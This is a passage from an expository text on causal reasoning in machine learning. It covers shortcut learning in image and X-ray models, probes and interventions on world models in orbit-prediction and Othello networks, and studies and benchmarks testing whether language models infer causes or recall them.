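Several successors let users state more of what they know. Stith and colleagues describe one that accepts partial knowledge of which variables affect which others, and they report sizeable gains from it. Others return a range of possible effects when the data don't determine a single one, or show how strong a hidden confounder would have to be to change the conclusion. In *Joint Learning of Factual and Counterfactual Worlds for Causal Prior-data Fitted Networks*, Danisman, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained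 networks on both outcomes of each simulated person, with and without treatment. This improved the estimates in most of their tests, and it allows a network to estimate how effects vary between individuals. But no real dataset contains both outcomes for anyone, so the network's estimate of the link between them still depends on the simulator.

Most of these networks return an effect without a graph, which makes it hard to find out why they gave a particular answer. *DCD-PFN* (2026) calls this approach "black-box fitting" and presents a network that recovers the graph. The simulator generates each artificial table from a known graph, so researchers can train a network to predict the graph just as they train one to predict an effect. A user who has the graph can at least see that an arrow runs from severity to treatment, and object if the nurses' notes contradict it.

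## Checking whether a trained predictor has learned a mechanism or a shortcut

Most predictors in use output only predictions, not a causal graph or the effect of an intervention, and even perfect predictions can be consistent with more than one mechanism. Yuan and Liu (2026), in *When Can World Models Recover Physical Laws?*, give the example of an object circling a fixed centre at a distance of one unit. The pull towards the centre might weaken with the square of the distance, as gravity does, or grow in proportion to it, as with a spring. If the two pulls are equally strong at one unit, they produce the same circle with the same timing, so nobody could determine which pull was acting from a recording of that circle, however long or precise.

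The two laws give different results if someone holds the object two units from the centre and lets go. The spring-like pull is then eight times as strong as the gravity-like one, and after 0.4 units of time the two predicted positions are about 0.14 units apart. If the sensor's readings have a standard deviation of 0.1, we can identify the right law from one release about three times in four, and from the average of sixteen releases more than 99% of the time.

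Examining a trained model requires an equivalent of that release. The easiest option is to change the model's inputs. Teaching it a new task reveals more, and altering its internal states can show what it uses to reach an answer.

### Changing the conditions

Tests on examples held back from training cannot expose a shortcut if those examples were made the same way as the training data. In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. The stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network could succeed by using shape, by using position, or by counting white pixels, since the moons were smaller. All three rules work equally well on new pictures made the same way, and nothing in the training pictures indicated that people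 intended the network to use shape. When the researchers moved the shapes around, the network did no better than guessing, so it had learned position.

Moving the shapes is a simple case of distribution shift, a difference between the conditions in which a model is trained and those in which it is used. Photographs contain many similar shortcuts. Networks have failed to recognise cows on a beach, labelled an empty green hillside as a herd of sheep, and classified a cat with an elephant's skin texture as an elephant. Larger datasets don't remove the problem, because most cows do stand on grass. Language models have learned shortcuts too, including in benchmarks meant to test their reasoning.

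Hospitals provide a natural test because each has its own equipment and habits. In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) used 158,323 chest X-rays from three institutions to measure how well networks trained in one place work in another. As Geirhos and colleagues recount, a network that detected pneumonia well at familiar hospitals did surprisingly badly at new ones. It had learned to identify the hospital almost perfectly, for example from a metal token on the scan, and used how common pneumonia was there to make its predictions.

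A model using this shortcut can appear to recognise pneumonia. Suppose two hospitals supply equal numbers of scans, and pneumonia appears in 40% of the first hospital's scans and 4% of the second's. Someone shows the model one scan with pneumonia and one without, and asks which is which. A model that recognised only the hospital, and guessed when both scans came from the same one, would be right about 76% of the time, but it could only guess on scans from a third hospital.

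*AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* reports that models that detected COVID-19 well on held-out X-rays from their own dataset lost half of their predictive performance on X-rays from other hospitals. Models trained on a dataset from a single region, which the researchers had expected to contain fewer shortcuts, also did well on X-rays from that dataset but badly on outside ones.

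A drop like this suggests that the model relied on something that differs between hospitals, but doesn't show what it is. Some of the drop could also come from harder cases or poorer images at the new site. Passing the test shows only that the model can handle the changes the testers tried. Researchers have proved that a system able to adapt to a wide enough range of changes must have learned a causal model, but testing at a handful of hospitals covers far less than that range.

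### When acting on a prediction makes it wrong

Some dangerous patterns would still hold at a different hospital. In the mid-1990s, a large research project tested whether machine learning could predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others as outpatients. One system produced readable rules, including one that patients with asthma were at lower risk. In *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015) explain how this rule arose.

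The pattern was real because hospitals usually sent asthmatic patients with pneumonia straight to intensive care, which worked so well that they died less often than other pneumonia patients. The low score was a correct estimate of P(death | asthma). But the project's purpose was to decide whom to send home, which depended on P(death | asthma, do(send home)). That probability was high because sending asthmatic patients home would have denied them the treatment that was keeping them alive. Testing the model at a second hospital would not have revealed the problem if that hospital also sent its asthmatic patients to intensive care.

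The project's most accurate models were neural networks. On one dataset, they gave a patient who died a higher risk score than a patient who survived in 86% of pairs. Logistic regression, a simpler method that gives each fact about a patient a fixed weight, did so in 77%. The researchers chose logistic regression anyway. It had learned the same pattern about asthma, but they could correct it by changing one weight. They could have repaired the networks too, but could not tell what else needed repair. For instance, pregnant women with pneumonia might also have had a low death rate only because doctors treated them aggressively.

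Caruana and colleagues later returned to the problem with a model that adds up a separate risk curve for each fact about the patient, plus a few terms for pairs of facts. On data from 14,199 patients, it was slightly more accurate than the other methods they tried, and it learned the asthma pattern again. Anyone inspecting it could see the asthma term and set it to zero or make it positive. Chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also lowered the predicted risk, and the researchers suspected the same explanation.

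A readable model lets people find such errors, but somebody still has to recognise them. The asthma rule stood out because it contradicted medical knowledge. A misleading rule that sounded plausible could have gone unnoticed.

### Teaching the model a new task

In the seventeenth century, Johannes Kepler described the planets' orbits as ellipses, which let him predict their positions very accurately. Isaac Newton's laws later explained the ellipses and also covered things that Kepler's geometry leaves out, such as force. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested whether a network trained to predict orbits had learned Newtonian mechanics. If it had, they reasoned, it should easily learn new tasks that depend on Newtonian quantities such as force.

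They simulated ten million solar systems and turned each into a sequence of planetary positions, with each coordinate sorted into one of 7,000 bins. They then trained a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, to predict the next position. Its predictions for new solar systems had an R² above 0.9999, where 1 is a perfect fit. Even a hundred steps ahead, its average squared error was about a thousandth of the error from assuming that the planet had not moved.

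The researchers next fine-tuned the network to output the gravitational force on each planet, using the true force at 1% of the points in our solar system. It did poorly on the remaining points. In a larger version with 10,000 simulated systems, they used symbolic regression to search for a short formula that fit the network's answers. Under Newton's law, the force is proportional to m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are the two masses and r is the distance between them. Five samples of solar systems produced five different formulas, all nonsensical. One was cos(cos(2.19 × m₁)), which contains neither the distance nor the second mass.

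The same search recovered Newton's law all five times from the predictions of a simple method that had access to the true masses, positions and velocities. This rules out a fault in the search. A planet's own mass barely affects its orbit around a much heavier sun, so the network could hardly have inferred that mass from the orbit. Vafa and colleagues reduced this problem by including two known forces from each test system in the fine-tuning data. They also trained a network on pairs of bodies with comparable masses, and the implied law was still wrong. The exact formulas deserve less weight, because symbolic regression will fit some formula to any bad predictions.

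### The inductive bias probe

Force is only one of the quantities in Newtonian mechanics. To test for the whole set, Vafa and colleagues devised the inductive bias probe. A model's inductive bias is its tendency to settle on some patterns rather than others when the examples leave several possible. One of their simpler cases shows how the probe works. A marker moves along a line of five positions, starting at position 1, and the model receives only the list of moves, such as R for right and L for left. The probe then proceeds as follows:

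1. Choose the state that the model ought to be tracking, which here is the marker's position.
2. Invent a task that depends only on the state, by assigning 0 or 1 at random to each position, and label 100 examples accordingly.
3. Fine-tune a copy of the model on those examples.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 with new random assignments to produce 100 copies.
5. Give every copy the same new sequences, and compare its answers on pairs of them.

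The sequences "R" and "R, R, L" both end at position 2. If the model tracks position, each copy should give both sequences the same answer, whichever answer that is. But "R" and "R, R" end at different positions, so about half of the copies should answer them differently. The probe has a score for each requirement:

Respecting state = P(same answer | same state)

Distinguishing state = 1 − P(same answer | different states)

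Vafa and colleagues rescale both scores so that 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative. Both scores are necessary because a model that always answered 0 would be perfect on the first and fail the second.

All five types of network tested made only legal moves on the line. Their scores were high when the line had few positions and fell as the line got longer. With five positions, the transformer scored 0.48 for respecting state and 0.68 for distinguishing it. For orbits, the researchers used tasks with numerical answers and compared the network with one that had access to the true state. The orbit network often gave similar answers for very different states and different answers for very similar ones.

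They also tested the networks on Othello, a game in which two players place discs on an eight-by-eight board. Each move must trap a line of the opponent's discs between two of the player's own, and the trapped discs then change colour. After the networks were trained on lists of moves, each one's top prediction was legal more than 99% of the time. The table compares them with networks that were fine-tuned without this training. The last column gives results for a separate task, deciding which player has more discs.

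| Network | Respecting state, untrained → trained | Distinguishing state, untrained → trained | Accuracy on who has more discs, untrained → trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| RNN | 0.23 → 0.63 | 0.99 → 0.80 | 76% → 79% |
| LSTM | 0.44 → 0.56 | 0.68 → 0.61 | 79% → 90% |
| Transformer | 0.71 → 0.70 | 0.84 → 0.62 | 75% → 96% |
| Mamba | 0.30 → 0.68 | 0.93 → 0.73 | 82% → 94% |
| Mamba-2 | 0.47 → 0.65 | 0.90 → 0.69 | 82% → 97% |

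Training on the game made every network worse at distinguishing boards, but it helped all of them learn to count discs. The networks had evidently learned something about the board, and Vafa and colleagues investigated what. The networks were more likely to treat two different boards as the same if both allowed exactly the same moves. When the researchers fine-tuned a network to reconstruct the board, it often got discs wrong but still got the legal moves right, which is all that predicting the next move requires.

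A low score on the probe means that a model does not build on the chosen state when it learns something new. The network may still contain information about that state. The examiner also has to specify the state in advance, so the probe can test whether the model has learned a known theory but cannot show what it has learned instead.

The same paper offers a little evidence about large language models. Vafa and colleagues gave three leading models of 2025 (o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) a planet's path in each of five simulated systems. They supplied the size of the force at 10 of the 450 points and asked for the rest, without saying that the numbers were forces. Most of the answers were poor, although anyone who recognised an inverse-square law could have completed each system from a single force value. The models' training text surely included Newton's law, but that was not enough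 for them to apply it here. However, the test was small and involved no fine-tuning, and stronger models have since replaced all three.

### What it took to find a force

In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) investigated why the orbit network had failed. They used linear probes, which fit a weighted sum of a network's internal numbers to a quantity of interest. They identified three obstacles and added a design constraint to overcome each.

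The first obstacle was that the network had only roughly learned which of the 7,000 bins are next to each other. Each bin starts training as a random list of numbers, so the network has to learn this from examples. The best linear probe for a planet's coordinates had an R² of 0.86, and a circular orbit came out as a set of fuzzy clouds. A network that cannot locate a planet accurately cannot compute its distance from the sun, let alone learn an inverse-square law. Using fewer bins would help, since doubling their number required about 2.2 times as much data to get an equally good map in small-scale tests. A simpler solution is to enter the coordinates as ordinary numbers, which preserves the smoothness of space.

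Ordinary numbers also let small errors build up, because the network uses its own predictions as inputs for the next step. The errors grew until the simulated planet fell into the sun or flew off into space. Liu and colleagues added random noise to the past positions during training, which helped the network recover from errors. With the right amount of noise, ordinary numbers gave better predictions than bins at every size of training set they tried.

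With these two constraints, the network learned a good version of Kepler's account, but not Newton's. When it could use the previous 100 positions, probes recovered the size and shape of each ellipse with an R² of about 0.998, but forces with only about 0.9. The third constraint limited the network to the last two positions, which raised the R² for forces to about 0.999 and lowered it for the ellipses to about 0.9.

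A standard approximation helps explain why. For short time steps,

next position ≈ current position + (current position − previous position) + acceleration × (time step)²

The first two terms continue the planet's motion in a straight line. The only missing part is the acceleration, which is the force divided by the planet's mass. Two positions are too few to fit an ellipse, but they are enough for a good prediction if the network can compute the force.

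The designers did not have to know the inverse-square law. The first two constraints are general enough to try on many problems, but the third relied on physics. Liu and colleagues tried a history of two positions because they knew that Newton's law is a second-order equation, in which position and velocity determine what happens next. They would not have chosen it by minimizing prediction error, because longer histories gave more accurate predictions, and the most accurate network was the one that fitted ellipses.

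The shortest history also worked partly because every simulated planet orbited the same sun. In Vafa and colleagues' data, the mass of the sun varied tenfold, so a network would need at least three positions, rather than two, to work out how strongly the sun pulls. Still, these constraints assume much less than some earlier designs. Vafa and colleagues mention a network that recovered the law of gravitation from orbital data, but its designers had built in Newton's laws of motion.

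Liu and colleagues' evidence comes from reading the network's internal numbers, and they had to know to look for a force. They speculate that a force-based network would also handle orbits unlike any in its training data. Testing the network on such orbits would be valuable, because a number that a probe can read may play no part in the network's predictions.

### Reading and altering internal states

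Othello has become the standard test case for finding out whether a network uses the information a probe can read from it. Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a transformer called Othello-GPT on 20 million games of random legal moves, giving it only the lists of moves, with no board or rules. Its top prediction was illegal 0.01% of the time. Memorisation could not explain this, because the error rate was still only 0.02% when the researchers left out every training game that began with a particular one of the four possible opening moves.

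They then trained probes to tell from the network's internal state whether each square was black, white or empty. The best probes had an error rate of 1.7%, compared with about 26% for similar probes on an untrained network. The trained network's internal state therefore contained information about the board, but the network might not have been using it.

To find out, Li and colleagues changed the internal state partway through the calculation until the probe reported a different board, for instance one with a white disc turned black. They let the network finish and compared its predicted moves with the legal moves on the altered board. Its predictions contained an average of 2.68 errors without the edit and 0.12 with it. When the researchers repeated the test with boards that no legal game could reach, the average fell from 2.59 errors to 0.06. No training game could have contained those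 boards, so the network was correctly predicting which moves would be legal in a hypothetical situation it had not seen in training.

This is an intervention in the same sense as a drug trial, except that the variable is inside the network. The intervention has to be made in the right place. Li and colleagues edited several layers in turn, because later layers otherwise restore some of the original information. *MetaOthello* (2026), which studies transformers that handle more than one version of the rules, reports that editing the last layer alone only relabels the output, because the calculation behind it is already done. Such an edit works well early in a game but less well as the game goes on.

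A probe can also fail because the examiner is looking for the wrong variable. Li and colleagues found that linear probes could not read the board accurately, and concluded that the network stored it in a more complicated form. In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) changed the labels from "black" and "white" to "mine" (the discs of the player about to move) and "yours" (the opponent's discs). The accuracy of linear probes rose from about 75% to as much as 99.6%. They could then change a disc by adding a fixed list of numbers to the internal state, which worked as well as the earlier, more complicated edits.

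Later work supports the basic finding. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025) trained seven language models on the game and found that they had learned very similar features of the board. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) summarises the usual account, in which the network first updates its representation of the board and then uses it to compute the legal moves.

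That account is incomplete. Nanda and colleagues found that, from about the middle of the game, the network often identified the legal moves at an earlier layer than the full board. It may have a quicker method for positions where few squares are empty and most of those are legal moves. But editing the network's representation of the board still changed its predictions late in the game, so it appears to use both methods.

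Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, propose four conditions for interpreting such results:

- A simple function, such as a weighted sum, can read the state of the world from the network's internal numbers. A sufficiently complex probe might work out the state for itself.
- No equally simple function can read that state from the input. Counts of which words appear together already contain a rough map of geography, for example, so finding a map inside a language model does not show that the network worked it out.
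- No equally simple function can read the state from the output, since the task would then have more or less required the network to represent it.
- The represented state affects the output, which researchers can test by altering it.

By design, these conditions cover only how a network represents the current state of the world, not whether it can work out the results of actions. A network could meet all four by tracking which patients are severely ill, without representing what a drug would do to them. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg also doubt that anyone will find a complete model of the world inside a general-purpose system, and expect at most partial models that operate in certain contexts.

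The Othello edits are compatible with Vafa and colleagues' finding that networks trained on the game have a weak bias towards the board. The edits show that Othello-GPT uses a representation of the board to predict moves, while the inductive bias probe tests whether a network relies on the board when it learns something new. Finding a representation that a network uses for one task therefore does not guarantee that the network will apply it to others.

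## What language models know about causes and how they learned it

Unlike the Othello networks, which learned from lists of moves that contained no statement of the rules, language models learn from text in which people have already written down what causes what. A current model will say that smoking causes lung cancer if asked, and will usually explain why. But it could have learned that answer from any of thousands of books.

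Causal knowledge means being able to repeat a cause that other people established. Causal inference means working out an unknown cause from evidence, such as a table of records or the results of an experiment. The epidemiologists who first linked smoking to lung cancer had to infer the link, while a student answering an exam question about it only has to remember it. Causal knowledge is useful because most of what anyone believes about causes comes from other people, but it is little help with a cause that nobody has discovered yet.

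A test can easily fail to distinguish causal reasoning from recall. If a model sees the hospital's undated table and recommends adjusting for severity, it may have worked through the possible causal graphs. It may also be repeating the textbook treatment of severity as a confounder, in which case it would recommend the same adjustment even if the drug had changed severity.

### High scores on familiar causes

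The best-known early test is *Causal Reasoning and Large Language Models* (2023), by Kıcıman, Ness, Sharma and Tan. It covered GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which are long out of date, but much of the later debate responds to it. In one task, the models were given the names of two variables, such as altitude and temperature, and had to decide which affects the other. The best score was 97% on about a hundred pairs, 13 points above the best earlier method. But the earlier methods used measurements without the variables' names, whereas the language models were given only the names, so the 97% measures causal knowledge.

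The pairs are also imperfect. *Causal Parrots* (Zečević, Willig and colleagues, 2023) points out that the dataset's creators do not guarantee its answers, and that some are educated guesses. One pair consists of the week of a measurement and the protein content of a cow's milk that week. Matching the dataset's answer for that pair is weak evidence of understanding causes.

Kıcıman and colleagues also reported scores of 92% on counterfactual questions and 86% on short stories in which the model had to judge whether an event was necessary or sufficient for the outcome. Zhao, Yan and Hu (2026), in *Contextual Causality with Large Language Models*, caution that the counterfactual questions were simple. The model was typically given one premise, such as a man dropping a glass, and asked what would have happened without it. Real cases often involve several interacting events and some unobserved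 ones.

Kıcıman and colleagues checked for memorised answers and found that the models could reproduce part of the cause-effect dataset. They argued that memorisation could not explain all of the results, because the models also did well on datasets created after their training data ended.

Sharma later worked on a more sceptical paper, *Realizing LLMs' Causal Potential Requires Science-Grounded, Novel Benchmarks* (Srivastava, Nagalapatti and colleagues, 2025). The researchers tested whether models such as GPT-4 had memorised the causal graphs commonly used as benchmarks, many of which date from the 1990s. They ran the same tests on four graphs that experts had drawn up recently. The scores below are F1 scores, which combine the share of a model's answers that are correct with the share of the correct answers that it found, and have a maximum of 1.

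| Graph | Listing the variables, given only the graph's name | Drawing the arrows, given the name and the variables |
|---|---|---|
| Asia (old) | 0.75 | 1.00 |
| Cancer (old) | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Earthquake (old) | 0.60 | 1.00 |
| Child (old) | 1.00 | 0.44 |
| Insurance (old) | 0.06 | 0.36 |
| Alarm (old) | 1.00 | 0.49 |
| All four new graphs | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The first column is the better evidence of memorisation. A model with good general knowledge could draw an arrow from smoking to cancer without having seen the Cancer graph, but it could not work out the exact list of variables in the Alarm graph from the name alone. The zeros in the second column may understate what language models can do, because a model questioned in a different way scored 0.54 on one of the new graphs, about Alzheimer's disease.

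That method scored 0.93 on the old Asia graph. Memorisation probably explains part of the gap, but the Alzheimer's graph is also harder. It combines the judgments of five experts who disagreed substantially, and it includes every arrow that at least two of them endorsed.

Even a language model that only recalls known facts can help a scientist, since most studies combine familiar variables with new ones. Independence tests leave many causal directions undetermined, and knowing that brain volume cannot affect a person's age can settle some of them. Srivastava and colleagues started the PC algorithm from a language model's graph, and the combination scored 0.67 on the Alzheimer's graph, better than either did alone.

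### Pearl's view and the causal parrots argument

Pearl has long doubted that such systems understand causes. In a 2018 interview with *Quanta Magazine*, he described deep learning's achievements as "just fitting a curve to data". In *The Book of Why*, published the same year, he wrote that deep learning had produced "machines with truly impressive abilities but no intelligence". Afifi-Sabet (2026), in *Quote of the day by computer scientist Judea Pearl*, presented that line as still capturing the main division in AI.

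Pearl also sided with the critics of large models on social media. Zečević and colleagues quote his comment: "These models are castles in the air. They have no foundations whatsoever." Their paper grew partly out of that remark. If Pearl was right, they needed to explain why language models often answer causal questions correctly. Their explanation runs as follows:

1. Passive data cannot determine the effects of interventions without further assumptions. This follows from the causal hierarchy theorem.
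2. Nothing prevents the data from containing those assumptions. An encyclopedia may state that temperature falls with altitude because of certain physical processes. To a system trained on text, this is another piece of text to predict.
3. Questions about causes tend to appear near statements that answer them, so a model can learn an association between the two.
4. Training strengthens that association because repeating the fact reduces prediction error.
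5. A model can therefore answer a causal question correctly without having any equation or graph for the things in question.

One of their examples uses the real association between a country's chocolate consumption and its number of Nobel laureates. Suppose half of all countries are wealthy. A wealthy country has a 50% chance of eating a lot of chocolate and, independently, a 50% chance of having many laureates. Other countries have neither. A quarter of all countries then have many laureates, but among countries that eat a lot of chocolate, half do. A table of chocolate and laureates cannot show whether making a country eat more chocolate would raise its chance of having many laureates. But a reader who also has the sentence "wealth affects both, and chocolate does not affect prizes" knows that the chance would still be 25% after such an intervention.

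Zečević and colleagues call the process that produces sentences about causes a meta structural causal model. Data passively observed from this model contain the answers to questions about interventions in another model. The researchers compare a language model that learns from those sentences to a parrot, because it repeats causal facts without modelling the causes.

The five steps show that recitation could produce correct answers. Zečević and colleagues also make the much stronger conjecture that recitation is the *only* way language models get causal questions right. To prove this, they say, someone would have to identify the process that put the causal facts into the training text, show that repeating those facts is the best way to reduce prediction error, and show that models do repeat them. They consider the first two infeasible in practice, so their experiments address only the last.

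In one experiment, language models were given chains such as "A causes B, B causes C" and asked whether A causes C. GPT-3 answered 45% of the questions correctly and GPT-4 answered all of them correctly, although GPT-4's training text may have included an earlier version of the paper. The models were also asked about every pair of variables in six small graphs. GPT-4's F1 scores were between 0.51 and 0.64 on five of the graphs. Changing the wording of a question could noticeably change the graph that GPT-3 produced.

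The sixth was the Earthquake graph, in which an alarm leads two neighbours, John and Mary, to call. GPT-4 replied that it had no information about whether they would call. Yet when Srivastava and colleagues gave the model the graph's name in their tests, it drew every arrow correctly. That looks much more like memory that depends on being given the name than like an understanding of alarms.

Another result fits the strong conjecture less well. Zečević and colleagues wrote some of the chains with invented words such as "Quab" and "Blaong", and GPT-4 answered all six of those questions correctly. Its training text is unlikely to have stated what causes a Blaong, so the model must have applied a general rule about chains. This is a modest achievement, because the questions supplied every causal link and the model only had to join them. Harder tests with invented variables require a model to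 work out the links itself.

### Learning to experiment by watching

According to the causal parrots argument, training text is passive data that happen to contain causal statements. In *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models*, Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2023) reply that text also records interventions and their outcomes. A report of a randomised trial is evidence about an intervention, even if the reader took no part in it. Descriptions of people fixing software also record what they changed and what happened next.

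A model could memorise those results and gain causal knowledge without becoming able to investigate anything new. Lampinen and colleagues asked whether a model could instead learn how to experiment. They trained a neural network to choose actions in a simulated world with five variables, A to E. Each episode had a new causal graph and new effect strengths. An expert program first set each variable in turn and observed the results. It then received a goal, such as making E as large as possible, and chose the best intervention.

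During training, the network only learned to predict the expert's actions from these records. It never acted or received a reward. In every training episode, D had no effect on E, either directly or through other variables. The researchers then let the network act in worlds where D was the best variable to change for raising E, or lay on the path from the best variable to E.

The network set each variable in turn, as the expert had done, and used what it observed to choose an intervention. If it had only memorised which variables matter, it would have ignored D. Its rewards were close to the best possible. The optimal strategy matched its behaviour better than any of the simple rules the researchers tested, such as repeating whichever earlier action had produced the highest value of E, or relying on correlations.

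In a larger version with ten variables, only five mattered in each episode, and a signal showed which ones. The expert experimented only on those five. After training, the network did the same for combinations of variables it had never seen the expert test.

The team also used a game in which objects differed in colour, shape and texture. One feature was secretly correct, and the network earned a reward for picking up an object that was unique in that feature. It could first use a "magic wand" to change objects and test its guesses. Networks trained on an expert's play learned to do this with new combinations of features. They learned more easily when also trained to predict short written explanations, such as a note that shape was the correct feature.

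Explanations had an even larger effect when the rewards did not show which feature mattered. In one set of records, the rewarded object was always unique in colour, shape and texture at once. The researchers trained some networks to predict explanations that mentioned shape, and others to predict explanations that mentioned colour or texture. When they later separated the features, each network tended to choose by the feature its explanations had mentioned.

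The last experiment used Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters trained only to predict text. The researchers put the wand game into words and gave the model four worked examples, in which the correct feature was always one of the same two. The model then had to play a round where the third feature was correct. It succeeded with examples that included explanations and reasoning, but not with examples that left them out.

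These results show that a learner can acquire a method for finding causes from passive training. They do not conflict with the hierarchy theorem, because the networks ran their own experiments before using a new graph. A network that could only observe the new graph could not find the right intervention. The training data also had to include an expert's interventions, and the researchers supplied as many different episodes as the network could use.

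The worlds were small too, with a fixed set of actions and graphs without loops. Lampinen and colleagues leave open whether the same approach would work in messier settings, and they expect active training to produce more reliable strategies. The Chinchilla experiment is the most relevant to language models, but it shows only that one model could continue a pattern of experimentation after a carefully chosen prompt. It doesn't show whether current models can plan and run useful experiments.

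Lampinen and colleagues also answer Pearl's objection that such training makes no reference to the world outside the data. They suggest that explanations in the text could supply that reference, since people who write explanations have often seen or changed the things they describe. A false explanation would presumably steer a network as effectively as a true one, judging by the game with indistinguishable features.

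### Whether a plausible explanation is an inference

If a homeowner finds the lawn wet in the morning, rain is a likely explanation. Philosophers use the term abduction for reasoning from an effect to a possible cause. A stronger version, inference to the best explanation, compares several possible explanations. A sprinkler could also have wet the lawn, but it would not have wet the street, so a wet street would make rain the better explanation.

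Language models are good at producing such explanations. In *What Kind of Reasoning (if any) is an LLM actually doing?*, Floridi, Morley and colleagues (2025) argue that this only looks like abduction. In their account, a model writes "it rained" because similar words tend to follow descriptions of wet lawns in its training text. It can propose an explanation but has no way to check whether it is true. They say that a model prompted to reason step by step imitates the way people write out their reasoning. They accept that this often improves the answers, and that models do well on multiple-choice tests of abduction.

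The point about checking holds for a model that answers from its training alone, since it can't go and look at the street. A system that can search records or run experiments can do some checking, although Floridi and colleagues consider the need for such additions evidence for their view.

Their argument about what happens inside the model is weaker. They note that a Bayesian network, which is also a statistical model, can find the most probable explanation of a patient's symptoms, and they describe this as effectively performing inference to the best explanation. Producing text from probabilities therefore doesn't rule out inference. Whether a language model makes inferences depends on how it calculates those probabilities, and the edits to Othello-GPT showed that a network trained only to predict moves can use a representation of the board to calculate them.

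A more useful test would vary the evidence, for example by adding that the street was dry or that the sprinkler was broken, and check whether the model's explanation changed accordingly. A model that had learned only which explanation usually goes with a wet lawn would still give rain as the cause, even when the street was dry.

### Related statements mistaken for explanations

School exams in some countries include questions that give an assertion and a reason, and test whether students know if the reason explains the assertion, as well as whether each is true. For example, one question gives the assertion that the cerebellum coordinates movement and the reason that the medulla controls coughing and sneezing. Both statements are true and about the brain, but the second does not explain the first.

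In *CLEAR-3K*, Liu, Baraniuk and Sonkar (2026) collected 3,008 of these questions from materials for the last four years of school and asked 21 language models, with between 0.5 and 72 billion parameters, whether each reason explained its assertion. The most informative questions were those in which both statements were true. The reason explained the assertion in 1,177 of these and did not in the other 718.

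| Model | Real explanations accepted | Non-explanations rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion parameters | 12% | 87% |
| Llama 3.3, 70 billion | 85% | 64% |
| Qwen3, 14 billion | 80% | 76% |
| Gemma 3, 27 billion | 93% | 36% |

The smallest models rejected almost everything, and several larger ones accepted too much. No model scored above 0.55 on these cases, on a scale where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. Liu and colleagues suggest that this is a limit on the causal reasoning of current models, but their sample cannot support that, because all 21 were small or medium-sized open models, much weaker than the leading systems of 2026.

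They also conclude that the models mistook similarity of meaning for explanation. When Qwen3 with 14 billion parameters wrongly accepted a reason, the two statements had an average similarity of 0.58, compared with 0.55 when it correctly rejected one. The other models they analysed showed the same pattern. But the typical spread within each group was about 0.08, so the groups overlap heavily. The finding is also an association, so something else about the similar pairs could have misled the models. An experiment could test this by rewording the statements to make them more or less similar without changing the facts.

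Some of the questions do not concern causes. About a quarter are mathematical. One of these asks whether the rule that two adjacent angles on a line add up to 180 degrees explains why one angle is 110 degrees when the other is 70. The rule does explain it, but neither angle causes the other.

Other studies have found that models infer causes too readily. Zhao and colleagues describe tests in which GPT models often reported a causal link between events that had none. One possible reason is that writers mark causes with words like "therefore" but rarely state that two events are unrelated. The bias isn't universal, since Qwen models sometimes did not infer a cause even when the text gave enough evidence for one. It also doesn't simply grow with model size. In one study, the bias was worse in models with up to 1.5 billion parameters, whereas models that small tended to reject explanations in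 CLEAR-3K.

### Overstated causes in the scientific literature

A model that reproduced its sources perfectly would also reproduce their mistakes. Calvin Isch, Timothy Dörr and colleagues at the University of Pennsylvania examined how often social scientists use causal language for evidence that shows only an association. They looked at cross-sectional studies, which measure everything at a single time, much like the hospital's undated table. For example, a cross-sectional survey might find more anxiety among heavy users of social media.

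The team used language models to classify 194,631 articles. Of these, 46% used causal language, according to the Annenberg School for Communication's *When Causality is Overstated, AI Can Help or Make It Worse* (October 2026). Silicon Canals, a news site, reports that the share stayed near 20% from 1980 to 2000 and then rose to over 60% by 2024. It adds that the team found the articles by searching for terms associated with cross-sectional methods, so the figures do not describe social science as a whole. The figures also measure only wording, and some of the causal claims may be true even though these studies could not establish them.

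The University of Pennsylvania's *Narrative License* describes experiments in which people were more likely to think a finding was causal if the abstract used causal phrasing. The effect was weaker when the abstract clearly labelled the study's design.

These articles make it risky for language models to take their causal knowledge from text. A model trained on them would see many associations presented as causes, and repeating those claims would reduce its prediction error as much as repeating true ones. Models can also add their own overstatements. The Pennsylvania team found that models asked to simplify a study or explain its practical implications often made an association sound more causal than the evidence justified. The models' summaries of the same paper could also vary with the user's attitudes and beliefs.

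The instructions made a difference, however. With certain prompts, the models' summaries contained fewer causal overstatements than the abstracts the scientists had written.

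## Testing causal reasoning on unfamiliar problems

Researchers can rule out recalled answers by asking a model about things nobody has written about. They usually invent the variables, state every fact needed for the answer in the question, and calculate the correct answer from a known causal graph. The model's training data may still contain similar questions.

*Can Large Language Models Infer Causation from Correlation?* (Jin, Liu and colleagues, 2023) introduced a test called Corr2Cause, which uses bare letters for its variables. A question might describe three variables, A, B and C, with no hidden variables. A and B are each associated with C but independent of each other. Must A be a direct cause of C? The answer is yes, because only A → C ← B produces this pattern, as with the two coins and the bell. If A and B are instead associated, but become independent among records with the same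 value of C, the answer is no, because three graphs fit that description and A affects C in only one of them.

The 17 language models in the study did little better than guessing. Fine-tuning on many such questions helped a great deal, but the fine-tuned models also failed when the researchers renamed the variables or rephrased the questions. The models all date from 2023 or earlier, so their low scores are a poor guide to current systems. The failure after renaming is more useful because it shows that a model can score well on invented problems by learning how the questions are written.

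### How CLadder generates its questions

CLadder, which Jin and another group of colleagues released in the same year, covers all three of Pearl's levels. More than 20 later evaluations of language models have used its data, according to Clarke, Karn and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Causal Reasoning in LLMs*, an audit of the test. CLadder is a program that writes questions, in three steps:

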